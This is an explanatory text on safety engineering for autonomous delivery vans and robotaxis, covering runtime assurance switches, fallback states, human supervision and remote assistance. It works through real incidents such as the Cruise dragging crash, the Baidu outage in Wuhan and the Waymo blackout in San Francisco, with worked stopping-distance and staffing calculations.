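The delivery vans never exceed 30 mph, so suppose the operator also has a larger van that carries parcels between depots by motorway, at 30 metres per second (67 mph). Its backup controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. By the same stopping-distance formula as before, it needs

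$$30 \times 0.5 + \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 15 + 75 = 90 \text{ metres}$$

The safe states are the combinations of speed and clear road in which the clear road is at least this long. At 30 metres per second, the switch must act while at least 90 metres remain.

If the switch checks ten times a second, the van travels 3 metres between checks. Suppose a stationary lorry is 94 metres ahead. A command to hold speed would leave 91 metres at the next check, which is enough to stop, so the switch allows it. A command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared would leave 90.99 metres, but the slightly faster van would need 91.10 metres to stop, so the switch rejects the command and applies the brakes.

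Full braking is an abrupt response to slight acceleration. A related method, active set invariance filtering, finds the safe command closest to the one the primary controller requested, which here would be to accelerate a little less. This gives a smoother ride but needs more computing power. A Simplex switch also needs a rule for handing control back, to avoid the repeated switching that hysteresis prevents in a monitor. Many designs keep the backup in control until the van meets a separate condition, such as coming to a complete stop.

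Working out the safe states is much harder when the road bends and other traffic is moving. Engineers can calculate them in advance, but for complicated machines they often have to settle for a region much smaller than the real one. Alternatively, the van's computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every check and see whether it ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still, but these predictions become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the quality of the estimate of the safe states limits any switching rule. The van brakes unnecessarily if it underestimates its safe states and too late if it overestimates them.

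With simulation, the backup does not have to find a safe path every time. If it fails to find one, the van can follow the last path that passed the check, provided it has kept that path.

### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on fighter aircraft since 2014, with the human pilot as the primary controller. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity.

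In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio to pull up. Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count is recent, since Lockheed Martin's text still describes a June 2019 installation on the F-35 as a plan. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths. The US Navy will install the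 system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Counting saves takes judgement, because the pilot might have recovered without help. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system. Lockheed Martin considers one of them a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three. The number of saves also doesn't give the system's failure rate, because it leaves out the times when the system should have acted and did not. Still, the Arizona recovery is hard to explain as anything other than a save.

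The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

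A fixed manoeuvre suits avoiding the ground unusually well, because the ground does not move, a map shows where it is, and the sky above a diving fighter is usually empty. Avoiding other aircraft is harder, and the Air Force's system for that considers nine manoeuvres. A version that combines the two systems also has to reject any manoeuvre that would avoid the other aircraft but hit the ground. A road vehicle has no escape as dependable as climbing, since a van that brakes hard may be hit from behind and one that swerves may hit someone in the next lane.

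### Minimal risk conditions

A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a fallback is meant to reach, often a stop in a safe place. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, warns that the name suggests more safety than the definition guarantees. The driving industry's standard vocabulary defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk may still be high, and a better option may exist.

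A van has several possible fallbacks:

| Fallback | What it requires | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue in a degraded mode, with a shorter list of permitted tasks | An accurate diagnosis of what has failed | The fault is worse than the diagnosis |
| Slow down | Brakes and some forward view | Faster traffic behind |
| Pull over | Steering, a view to the side and somewhere to stop | Hitting someone on the way |
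| Stop in lane | Brakes | Being hit from behind, or blocking an ambulance |
| Keep essential functions running | Power and communications | The power runs out before help arrives |

Halving the speed more than halves the stopping distance, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. The motorway van needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only 26 from 15. The 25 mph limit suggested earlier for a delivery van with a film on its sensor cover on a wet road is a degraded mode that relies on this.

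Some machines cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a fixed-wing aircraft, which may circle in clear air as its fallback, and a spacecraft, which can move to a safe orbit. For these machines, the fallback consists entirely of keeping essential functions running. Even a stopped van needs its hazard lights, cameras and phone link, and it would need doors that open if it carried passengers.

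An autonomous vehicle needs more than one minimal risk condition, because the best ones tend to need the most working equipment. A van whose side camera has failed cannot safely pull over, although it may be able to continue slowly to a lay-by directly ahead. A van that has lost its steering can only stop in lane. The designer ranks the options, and the van chooses the highest one that its working equipment allows. If something else fails on the way, it moves down the list.

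The ranking also has to change with the surroundings. Stopping in lane may be safer than squeezing between parked cars on a quiet residential street, but it is close to the worst option for a van in the middle lane of a motorway.

### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi was crossing a junction in San Francisco beside a car with a human driver. The other car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the taxi's lane. Koopman reconstructs what happened next using an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

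The pedestrian entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. If the taxi had started to brake at that moment, it would have avoided her completely. It sent its first braking and steering commands only 0.25 seconds before the impact, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

About a twentieth of a second later, the taxi moved again. Its software had classified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

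The taxi might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because one wheel was spinning against the resistance of her body, and the loss of grip triggered a degraded mode that gradually stopped the taxi. This simple check worked even though the software never established why the wheel was slipping. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person.

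The investigators found no hardware or software fault to blame. Pulling over would have cleared the lane and been a sensible response to the side impact the software had wrongly detected. But doing so safely depends on the vehicle correctly detecting what is around and underneath it, which a collision makes uncertain. Even the report for Cruise accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

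Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged the decision to move so quickly. He recommends that a vehicle stay still after a crash until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, and that it wait briefly for remote assistance. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a few minutes.

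### Wuhan, March 2026

Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, China, had the opposite problem. At around 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police began receiving reports of Baidu taxis stopping in the road. The next day, police said more than 100 had stopped and gave "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, according to *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Some taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (The Standard) reported that the doors opened but some passengers were afraid to get out, and that, according to local media, some were stuck for nearly two hours.

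Police said that nobody was hurt. A commentary published on a Chinese news site that July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), adds that several cars rear-ended others because they could not avoid the stopped taxis in time. It also says more specifically that the taxis stopped where they were under a "minimal risk strategy", triggered when they lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers. If this unofficial explanation is correct, the fallback put passengers in danger while working as its designers intended.

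Stopping in lane may be tolerable for one taxi on a slow street, where help can come in minutes. In Wuhan, some taxis stopped on fast streets, and so many stopped at once that help took far longer. Three months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had also stopped many Waymo taxis.

The risk is much greater when many vehicles stop at once. The comparison of envelopes assumed that one exit in 100,000 might end in a collision. Suppose that figure is for a van that waits five minutes in a traffic lane, and that the risk grows in proportion to the wait. If a network failure stops all 1,000 delivery vans for two hours, each waits 24 times as long, and the total risk equals that of 24,000 ordinary exits, or nearly a year's worth under the wide envelope.

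A driverless vehicle that loses its data connection can usually still see and steer, so it doesn't need to stop immediately. It could, for example, finish crossing a junction and park in the next side street. According to the same commentary, a draft of a compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the vehicle's own systems to respond sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported in July that authorisations for robotaxis were in force again in China after a suspension of several months.

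The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. A rule of always stopping would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, where Cruise's taxi moved when it should have stayed still, but not the stranding in Wuhan, where many of Baidu's taxis should have moved. A rule of always clearing the lane would have had the opposite result. A vehicle therefore needs some diagnosis of the problem before it can choose a fallback, and a cautious default for when it has none.

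### Can a verified backup make the whole system safe?

In theory, a correctly designed switch and backup keep a machine safe indefinitely, whatever the primary controller does. Hobbs and colleagues prove this for mathematical models of machines and note that the guarantee does not hold if the real machine differs significantly from its model.

Suppose the motorway van's switch assumes that the van can brake at 6 metres per second squared, but rain has reduced this to 4. The van now needs 127.5 metres to stop, but the switch still waits until only 90 metres remain. The van hits the lorry at about 17 metres per second, or 39 mph, even though the switch and the backup controller both did what engineers had verified. The engineers could have the switch always assume a wet road, but then it would interrupt the primary controller 37.5 metres too early on dry roads.

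A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If salt film has cut the detection range to 75 metres, and the switch treats the road as clear whenever no obstacle is detected, the van will hit a stationary lorry at about 30 mph even on a dry road. The primary controller uses the same sensor, so it would not have braked earlier.

The 90-metre calculation also assumes that nothing new enters the road ahead. If a car cuts in 20 metres in front of the van and brakes hard, the van may go from a safe state to an unrecoverable one between two checks. Adjusting the switch cannot prevent that. The van would have to drive more slowly near other traffic, or the primary controller would have to anticipate the car, and nobody has verified that kind of judgement.

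Auto GCAS has its own shared dependencies, including GPS and a digital terrain database, as the Air Force Research Laboratory explains, and its requirements forbid it to activate if a supporting subsystem has failed. The restriction is necessary because an aircraft with false attitude data might roll upside down and pull into the ground. But the same failure can also increase the pilot's need for protection. In December 2023, an F-16 off South Korea lost its main and backup navigation systems in bad weather, and the pilot had to eject (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, 2024). Under those requirements, such a failure would probably disable Auto GCAS as well.

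A former F-16 instructor in Taiwan made a similar point after an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026. Many people asked whether Auto GCAS, which Taiwan had not yet fitted to its aircraft, would have saved the pilot. The instructor, quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), cautioned against blaming the system's absence, because it takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed.

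A small share of common causes can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose a van's primary controller issues a dangerous command once every 10,000 miles, and the switch and backup together fail to correct one in 1,000 of them. If $\lambda_p$ is the rate of dangerous commands, $b$ is the chance that the fallback fails for reasons of its own, and $c$ is the share of dangerous commands whose cause also disables the fallback, the collision rate is

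$$\lambda = \lambda_p\,[\,c + (1-c)\,b\,]$$

| Share of common causes ($c$) | Chance that the fallback fails by itself ($b$) | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.10 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 0.5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 |

If every collision injures someone, the first row is well within the operator's limit of one injury crash per million miles, and the second exceeds it. Making the backup ten times more reliable, as in the third row, barely helps, while halving the share of common-cause failures helps much more. An engineer with money for one improvement would therefore do better to give the switch its own radar, computer and power supply than to keep refining the braking software.

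Separate equipment cannot correct a mistake that both design teams share, such as forgetting that the road outside the depot freezes in January.

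## Human intervention on site and from a distance

People can catch a mistake that a van's primary controller and its backup share. For example, a depot worker who slipped on the ice this morning knows that the road outside freezes, even if neither controller's design team thought of it. People can also free a van that has stopped safely but cannot find a way to continue. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a person supervising an autonomous system needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as physical controls or a communication link.

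### A time budget for stepping in

To step in, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act. As with the vans' alarms, all of this has to fit into the time available before harm becomes unavoidable:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{available}}$$

Suppose the operator puts a supervisor with a brake pedal in each delivery van for its first winter. A van with a film on its sensor cover is doing 30 mph on a wet road when a person comes into the supervisor's view 60 metres ahead. The van needs 29.2 metres to stop, so the supervisor has 2.3 seconds to press the pedal, the time the van takes to cover the other 30.8 metres. An attentive supervisor might take half a second to notice the person, half a second to understand that the van is not slowing, 0.3 seconds to decide and half a second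 to reach the pedal. The total is 1.8 seconds, so the van stops in time. If the supervisor first spends two seconds finishing a text message, the van hits the person at about 28 mph.

Even a supervisor who is watching the road may wait to see whether the van brakes by itself, which is reasonable when it nearly always does. With a clean cover, the van would detect the person at 50 metres. If the supervisor starts the same 1.8-second sequence only at that point, the van hits the person at about 11 mph. Supervising a machine can therefore leave less time to respond than driving it, because some of the available time passes while the supervisor waits to see whether the machine will act.

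*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) uses "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before someone corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and on the time between failure and correction. With a human "in the loop", the machine stops after each task and waits for approval, so a slow supervisor mostly just delays the work. With a human "on the loop", as Anduril describes its drone in its marketing, the machine carries on in the meantime, so the damage grows the longer the supervisor takes to intervene. The supervisor with the brake pedal is on the loop, while a van that waits at a junction for permission to cross has a human in the loop, at least for that decision.

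### Takeover experiments

Some automated cars let the driver do something else until the car requests a takeover. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* uses "takeover time" to mean the time from the car's request to the start of manual driving.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied how long drivers need to take control from an automated car when there is no emergency. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph with and without a distracting task (Claims Journal, 2017). They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017), during which a car at 70 mph travels between 59 and about 800 metres. The distracting task made responses slower and more variable. The researchers therefore advise designers to plan for the whole range,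 not only the average.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, reports a much lower figure, a mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They responded later when they were holding a phone or tablet. The two results are compatible because Eriksson and Stanton's drivers had no reason to hurry. The 2.72-second average comes from mostly urgent tests and indicates how soon a typical driver can start to respond. To give everyone a calm handover, a car may have to keep driving for 25.7 seconds.

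Real cars may give far less warning than either figure. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two cars in situations where the automation reached its limits and the car left its lane. The cars requested a takeover an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on those requests would almost always be too late. The study gives 2.72 seconds as the minimum for a safe takeover, but that figure is an average, so many drivers would need longer.

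A driver who puts a hand on the wheel does not necessarily have control of the situation. *Tunneled In* (2017) describes an experiment in which the automation was cut off for 30 simulator drivers 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a curve, and concludes that people busy with another task need more time. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites other researchers who found that drivers in some situations almost never regained stable control, and who recommended that the car stop by itself without requesting a takeover.

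A takeover request can also have a deadline and a fallback. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulator in which participants could sleep on a reclined seat. To request a takeover, the car raised the seat and gave a spoken warning, with a tone every five seconds and then a continuous one. If the participant had not taken over after 30 seconds, the car stopped. Thirty seconds would have been enough for every driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study, though those drivers were awake. At 70 mph, a car travels almost a kilometre in that time, so it must predict the end of its operating envelope from that distance. This is possible for roadworks marked on a map, but not for a pedestrian.

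### Ironies of automation

More warning helps only if the person can use it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes this harder. Designers automate the parts of a job they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they seldom use. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something unusual is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may require the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely need to intervene.

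Norman Mackworth measured the loss of vigilance in the 1940s, after wartime radar operators were found to miss signals late in their watches. His participants watched a pointer move around a dial and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even within a short session. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a tool among other objects on a screen, much as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

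Over-trust adds to the problem, because someone who trusts a machine may not check it even when wide awake. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this in 1993 with a simulated flight task, in which participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose program had a constant level of reliability caught only about a third of its failures, while those whose program kept changing in reliability caught about four-fifths. An operator of delivery vans is trying to achieve the kind of steady performance that led participants to check less.

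The ICRC names the "moral buffer" as a weakness of human supervision, along with automation bias and lack of awareness. The term means that a machine between people and a decision can weaken their sense of responsibility for it. Ordinary distraction can do as much harm. US crash investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone before the 2018 Uber crash, and they also faulted Uber for not guarding against complacency among its drivers.

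### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people were supervising the missiles. The first, on 23 March 2003, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both of its crew died. The Patriot software had classified it as a radar-seeking missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired after receiving no identification signal from the aircraft. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist.

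The Tornado case met two of the Red Cross's conditions, at least on paper. The Patriot crew could have declined to fire, and British investigators put the time available at about a minute, more than twice what the slowest simulator driver needed. But the crew lacked awareness, because the incoming missile symbol on their screen was the software's classification and not independent evidence. Poor communications had largely cut the battery off from units that might have corrected it, and the operators had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In the F/A-18 case, by some accounts, even the mechanism for intervening failed, because an order to make the launchers ready was enough to fire a system set to automatic.

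The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. A classifier that mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 sorties would still have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Operators who trusted every symbol could not have picked out the four. The board called for more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

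### A better van with a worse supervisor

Improving the machine can undo part of its own benefit by making the supervisor less alert. Suppose the delivery vans at first leave their envelope once every 1,000 miles without responding correctly, and their supervisors catch 99% of these departures. If $d$ is the rate of departures per mile and $c$ is the share that supervisors catch, the rate of uncaught departures is

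$$u = d(1-c)$$

Better software then cuts departures to one per 100,000 miles, and the catch rate falls to 80%. The fleet drives 50 million miles a year.

| Departures | Catch rate | Departures a year | Uncaught departures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 99% | 50,000 | 500 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 80% | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 80% | 500 | 100 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 99% | 500 | 5 |

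The vans have become 100 times better, but uncaught departures have fallen only fivefold, from 500 to 100. An operator who assumed that supervisors would remain as effective as before would expect 5. In the second row, a tenfold improvement in the vans has doubled the number of uncaught departures. This can happen partway through a development programme while the engineers' charts show steady progress.

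These catch rates are invented, but the laboratory results suggest that 80% may be too high. Each supervisor would see about 50 departures a year at the original rate, enough to stay in practice, but only one every two years at the improved rate. A catch rate that the operator measured early in the trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the supervisors will catch departures a year later.

### Keeping supervisors alert

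One remedy is to give the task back to people occasionally. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy returned the engine-monitoring task to participants for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. A van's supervisor could drive one delivery round a week by hand, which would also slow the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge.

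The operator can also stage rare events so that supervisors see them more often. Airports project fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags to keep screeners alert. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. One staged departure a week for each van supervisor, in a simulator or at the depot, would add up to 52,000 a year across the fleet. These tests would also let the operator measure the current catch rate instead of guessing it, although supervisors may learn to recognise the staged cases.

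This evidence comes mostly from sessions of an hour or two at a screen, so it is much less certain that the benefits last through months of night shifts.

There is even less evidence on working hours. In early 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), described their remote staff's working conditions in letters to US senator Edward Markey. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility's staff work for under eight hours and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Given Mackworth's results, May Mobility's schedule looks better for a task that needs constant attention, but neither company reported how its schedule affects errors.

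Redesigning the job may help more than any of these. If a van can stop safely and request help, nobody has to watch it for months waiting for a failure. Remote assistance relies on this ability, but it doesn't help with departures the van doesn't recognise.

### What remote helpers may do

A remote helper might suggest a path around an obstacle or confirm that a traffic light is out, but the vehicle still drives itself. The companies' letters describe differences in what helpers may do, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, adds figures for the delay in transmitting information.

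| Company | What a helper may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
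| Waymo | Give advice or suggest a path | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. According to Waymo's letter, nobody had used it outside training.

Delay matters most when a person is steering. A van at 30 mph covers 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so a remote driver would be reacting to an out-of-date view of the road. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. When a stationary van is waiting for permission to move, a person takes much longer to look and answer than the signal takes to travel. Cruise's remote staff connected too late to prevent the dragging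 of a pedestrian in 2023, so remote assistance is not a reliable way to prevent a collision.

A cyclist may ride into the suggested path while the helper is answering. The companies reply that their vehicles check every suggestion against current conditions and reject unsafe ones. This check protects well against outdated information about obstacles, but less well against a wrong answer to the vehicle's question. A car that requests help because it can't interpret a scene may have no independent grounds for rejecting the interpretation it receives. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a helper and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

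An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that regulators should know what each helper can authorise, how the company logs each authorisation, and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. The vans' operator might let any helper approve a detour but require a second person to approve driving through a red light when a police officer signals the van to proceed.

The arrangement also has to work when the connection fails. Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox told Markey that their vehicles can reach a safe state without a connection. Aurora told him that its trucks would pull off the freeway if no helper responded. This is the right design, provided the vehicles do not stop in a traffic lane, as some of Baidu's taxis did in Wuhan.

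### How many vans one helper can serve

The vans' monitor raised about 1,500 alarms a day. If every alarm needs a helper for two minutes, the work comes to 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, a day. The average number of helpers busy at any moment is

$$a = \lambda s = \frac{1{,}500}{1{,}440} \times 2 \approx 2.1$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of requests per minute and $s$ is the minutes each one takes. About two people are busy on average, but two are not enough, because slightly more work arrives than they can finish and the queue never stops growing.

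Even three will sometimes keep vans waiting, since requests arrive in clumps. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the effect for telephone exchanges. With $c$ helpers on duty, the chance that a new request has to wait is

$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the average wait is $P(\text{wait}) \times s/(c-a)$. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, at the same average rate all day, and that the time each one takes varies randomly around two minutes. The last column below shows what happens if 300 vans request help at once and nobody else does.

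| Helpers on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait | Time to clear 300 requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 63 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 4 | 20% | 12 seconds | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 5 | 7% | 3 seconds | 2 hours |

On an ordinary day, five helpers are busy less than half the time, and a manager trying to save money would probably cut one. But when 300 vans stop together, those five need two hours to clear the requests. If the ordinary alarms keep arriving, only about three helpers' worth of time is left for the queue, which then takes nearly three and a half hours to clear. To clear all 300 requests within five minutes, the operator would need 120 helpers, nearly all of whom would have nothing to do on most days.

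A ratio of helpers to vehicles therefore means little unless the operator states how many vehicles may need help at the same time. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* reported about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have loosened the rule, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*. At one to three, the vans' operator would employ 333 people per shift to do work that normally occupies two.

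All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Without that rate, outsiders can't work out whether 70 helpers are enough. It can also be hard to tell whether vehicles need help more or less often than before. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but a smaller share doesn't show that the total has fallen.

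Answering many vans together is a cheaper way to handle a surge. If the 300 vans are waiting at 30 junctions for the same reason, five helpers could make one decision per junction and finish in 12 minutes. But one wrong answer would then send ten vans into the same mistake. The operator can also stop sending out new vans while the helpers are busy. Zoox's letter describes a similar practice, in which the company tracks its helpers' workload in real time and can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre, or make fewer robotaxis available.

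### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a helper before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

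Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began recalling some of them because its own depots were losing power. At about 5 p.m., the cars sent far more requests for confirmation than usual, so answers took longer and some cars stayed at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

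Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is almost certainly a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

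Few of the stops needed a tow truck, but a stopped car can do a lot of harm before it drives on. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut. The surge of requests also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so both the cars and the people trying to report a blocked road were waiting for Waymo.

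The published staffing figure does not explain the backlog. According to Waymo's letter, a typical exchange with a helper lasts only seconds. If 70 helpers had each taken 20 seconds per request, they could have answered 210 requests a minute, enough to serve all 829 cars every four minutes. Either fewer helpers were available to San Francisco that evening, or the requests took much longer than usual. Helpers also serve other cities and may answer only the types of request they have qualified for. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have slowed some exchanges. Waymo has not published its staffing for that day, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to disclose its ratio of helpers to vehicles or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

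Koopman, the safety researcher who reconstructed the Cruise crash, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports him, since the lights had been failing for five hours before the surge and nearly another hour passed before Waymo suspended the service. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the outage showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

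More helpers might not have cleared every junction. Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrive may give a car permission to move while another robotaxi is in its way. Someone has to look at the whole street and decide which car should go first.

Waymo has since added an alert that triggers when requests about dark traffic lights rise suddenly, so that managers can act earlier. It can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. Because the second change removes some of the human checks, its safety depends on how well the cars cross dark junctions without them. Waymo reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Helpers had confirmed some of those crossings,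 and many took place in the same slow traffic on the same evening, so they are weaker evidence than 7,000 independent crossings without help would be. That many independent crossings without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in about 2,300, at 95% confidence.

The operator of the delivery vans could test how well its own helpers would cope with a power cut before one happens. On a quiet Sunday, it could have 300 parked vans request help at the same moment and measure how long the last one waits for an answer.

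## Verifying reliability after deployment

A Sunday drill tests the helpers only once, and the crews, the weather and the software all change after the launch tests end. The operator therefore has to keep measuring the fleet in ordinary service to know whether it still meets its limits. This work has four steps.

1. Record exposure by condition. Each van logs its miles and its encounters with closed roads, along with the road type, rain, light, state of the sensor cover and software version at the time.
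2. Count the harms, near misses, fallbacks and requests for help in each condition.
3. Draw a random sample of uneventful driving and look for mistakes that nobody noticed.
4. Decide how high each count must go to trigger an investigation, and write the level down before seeing the data.

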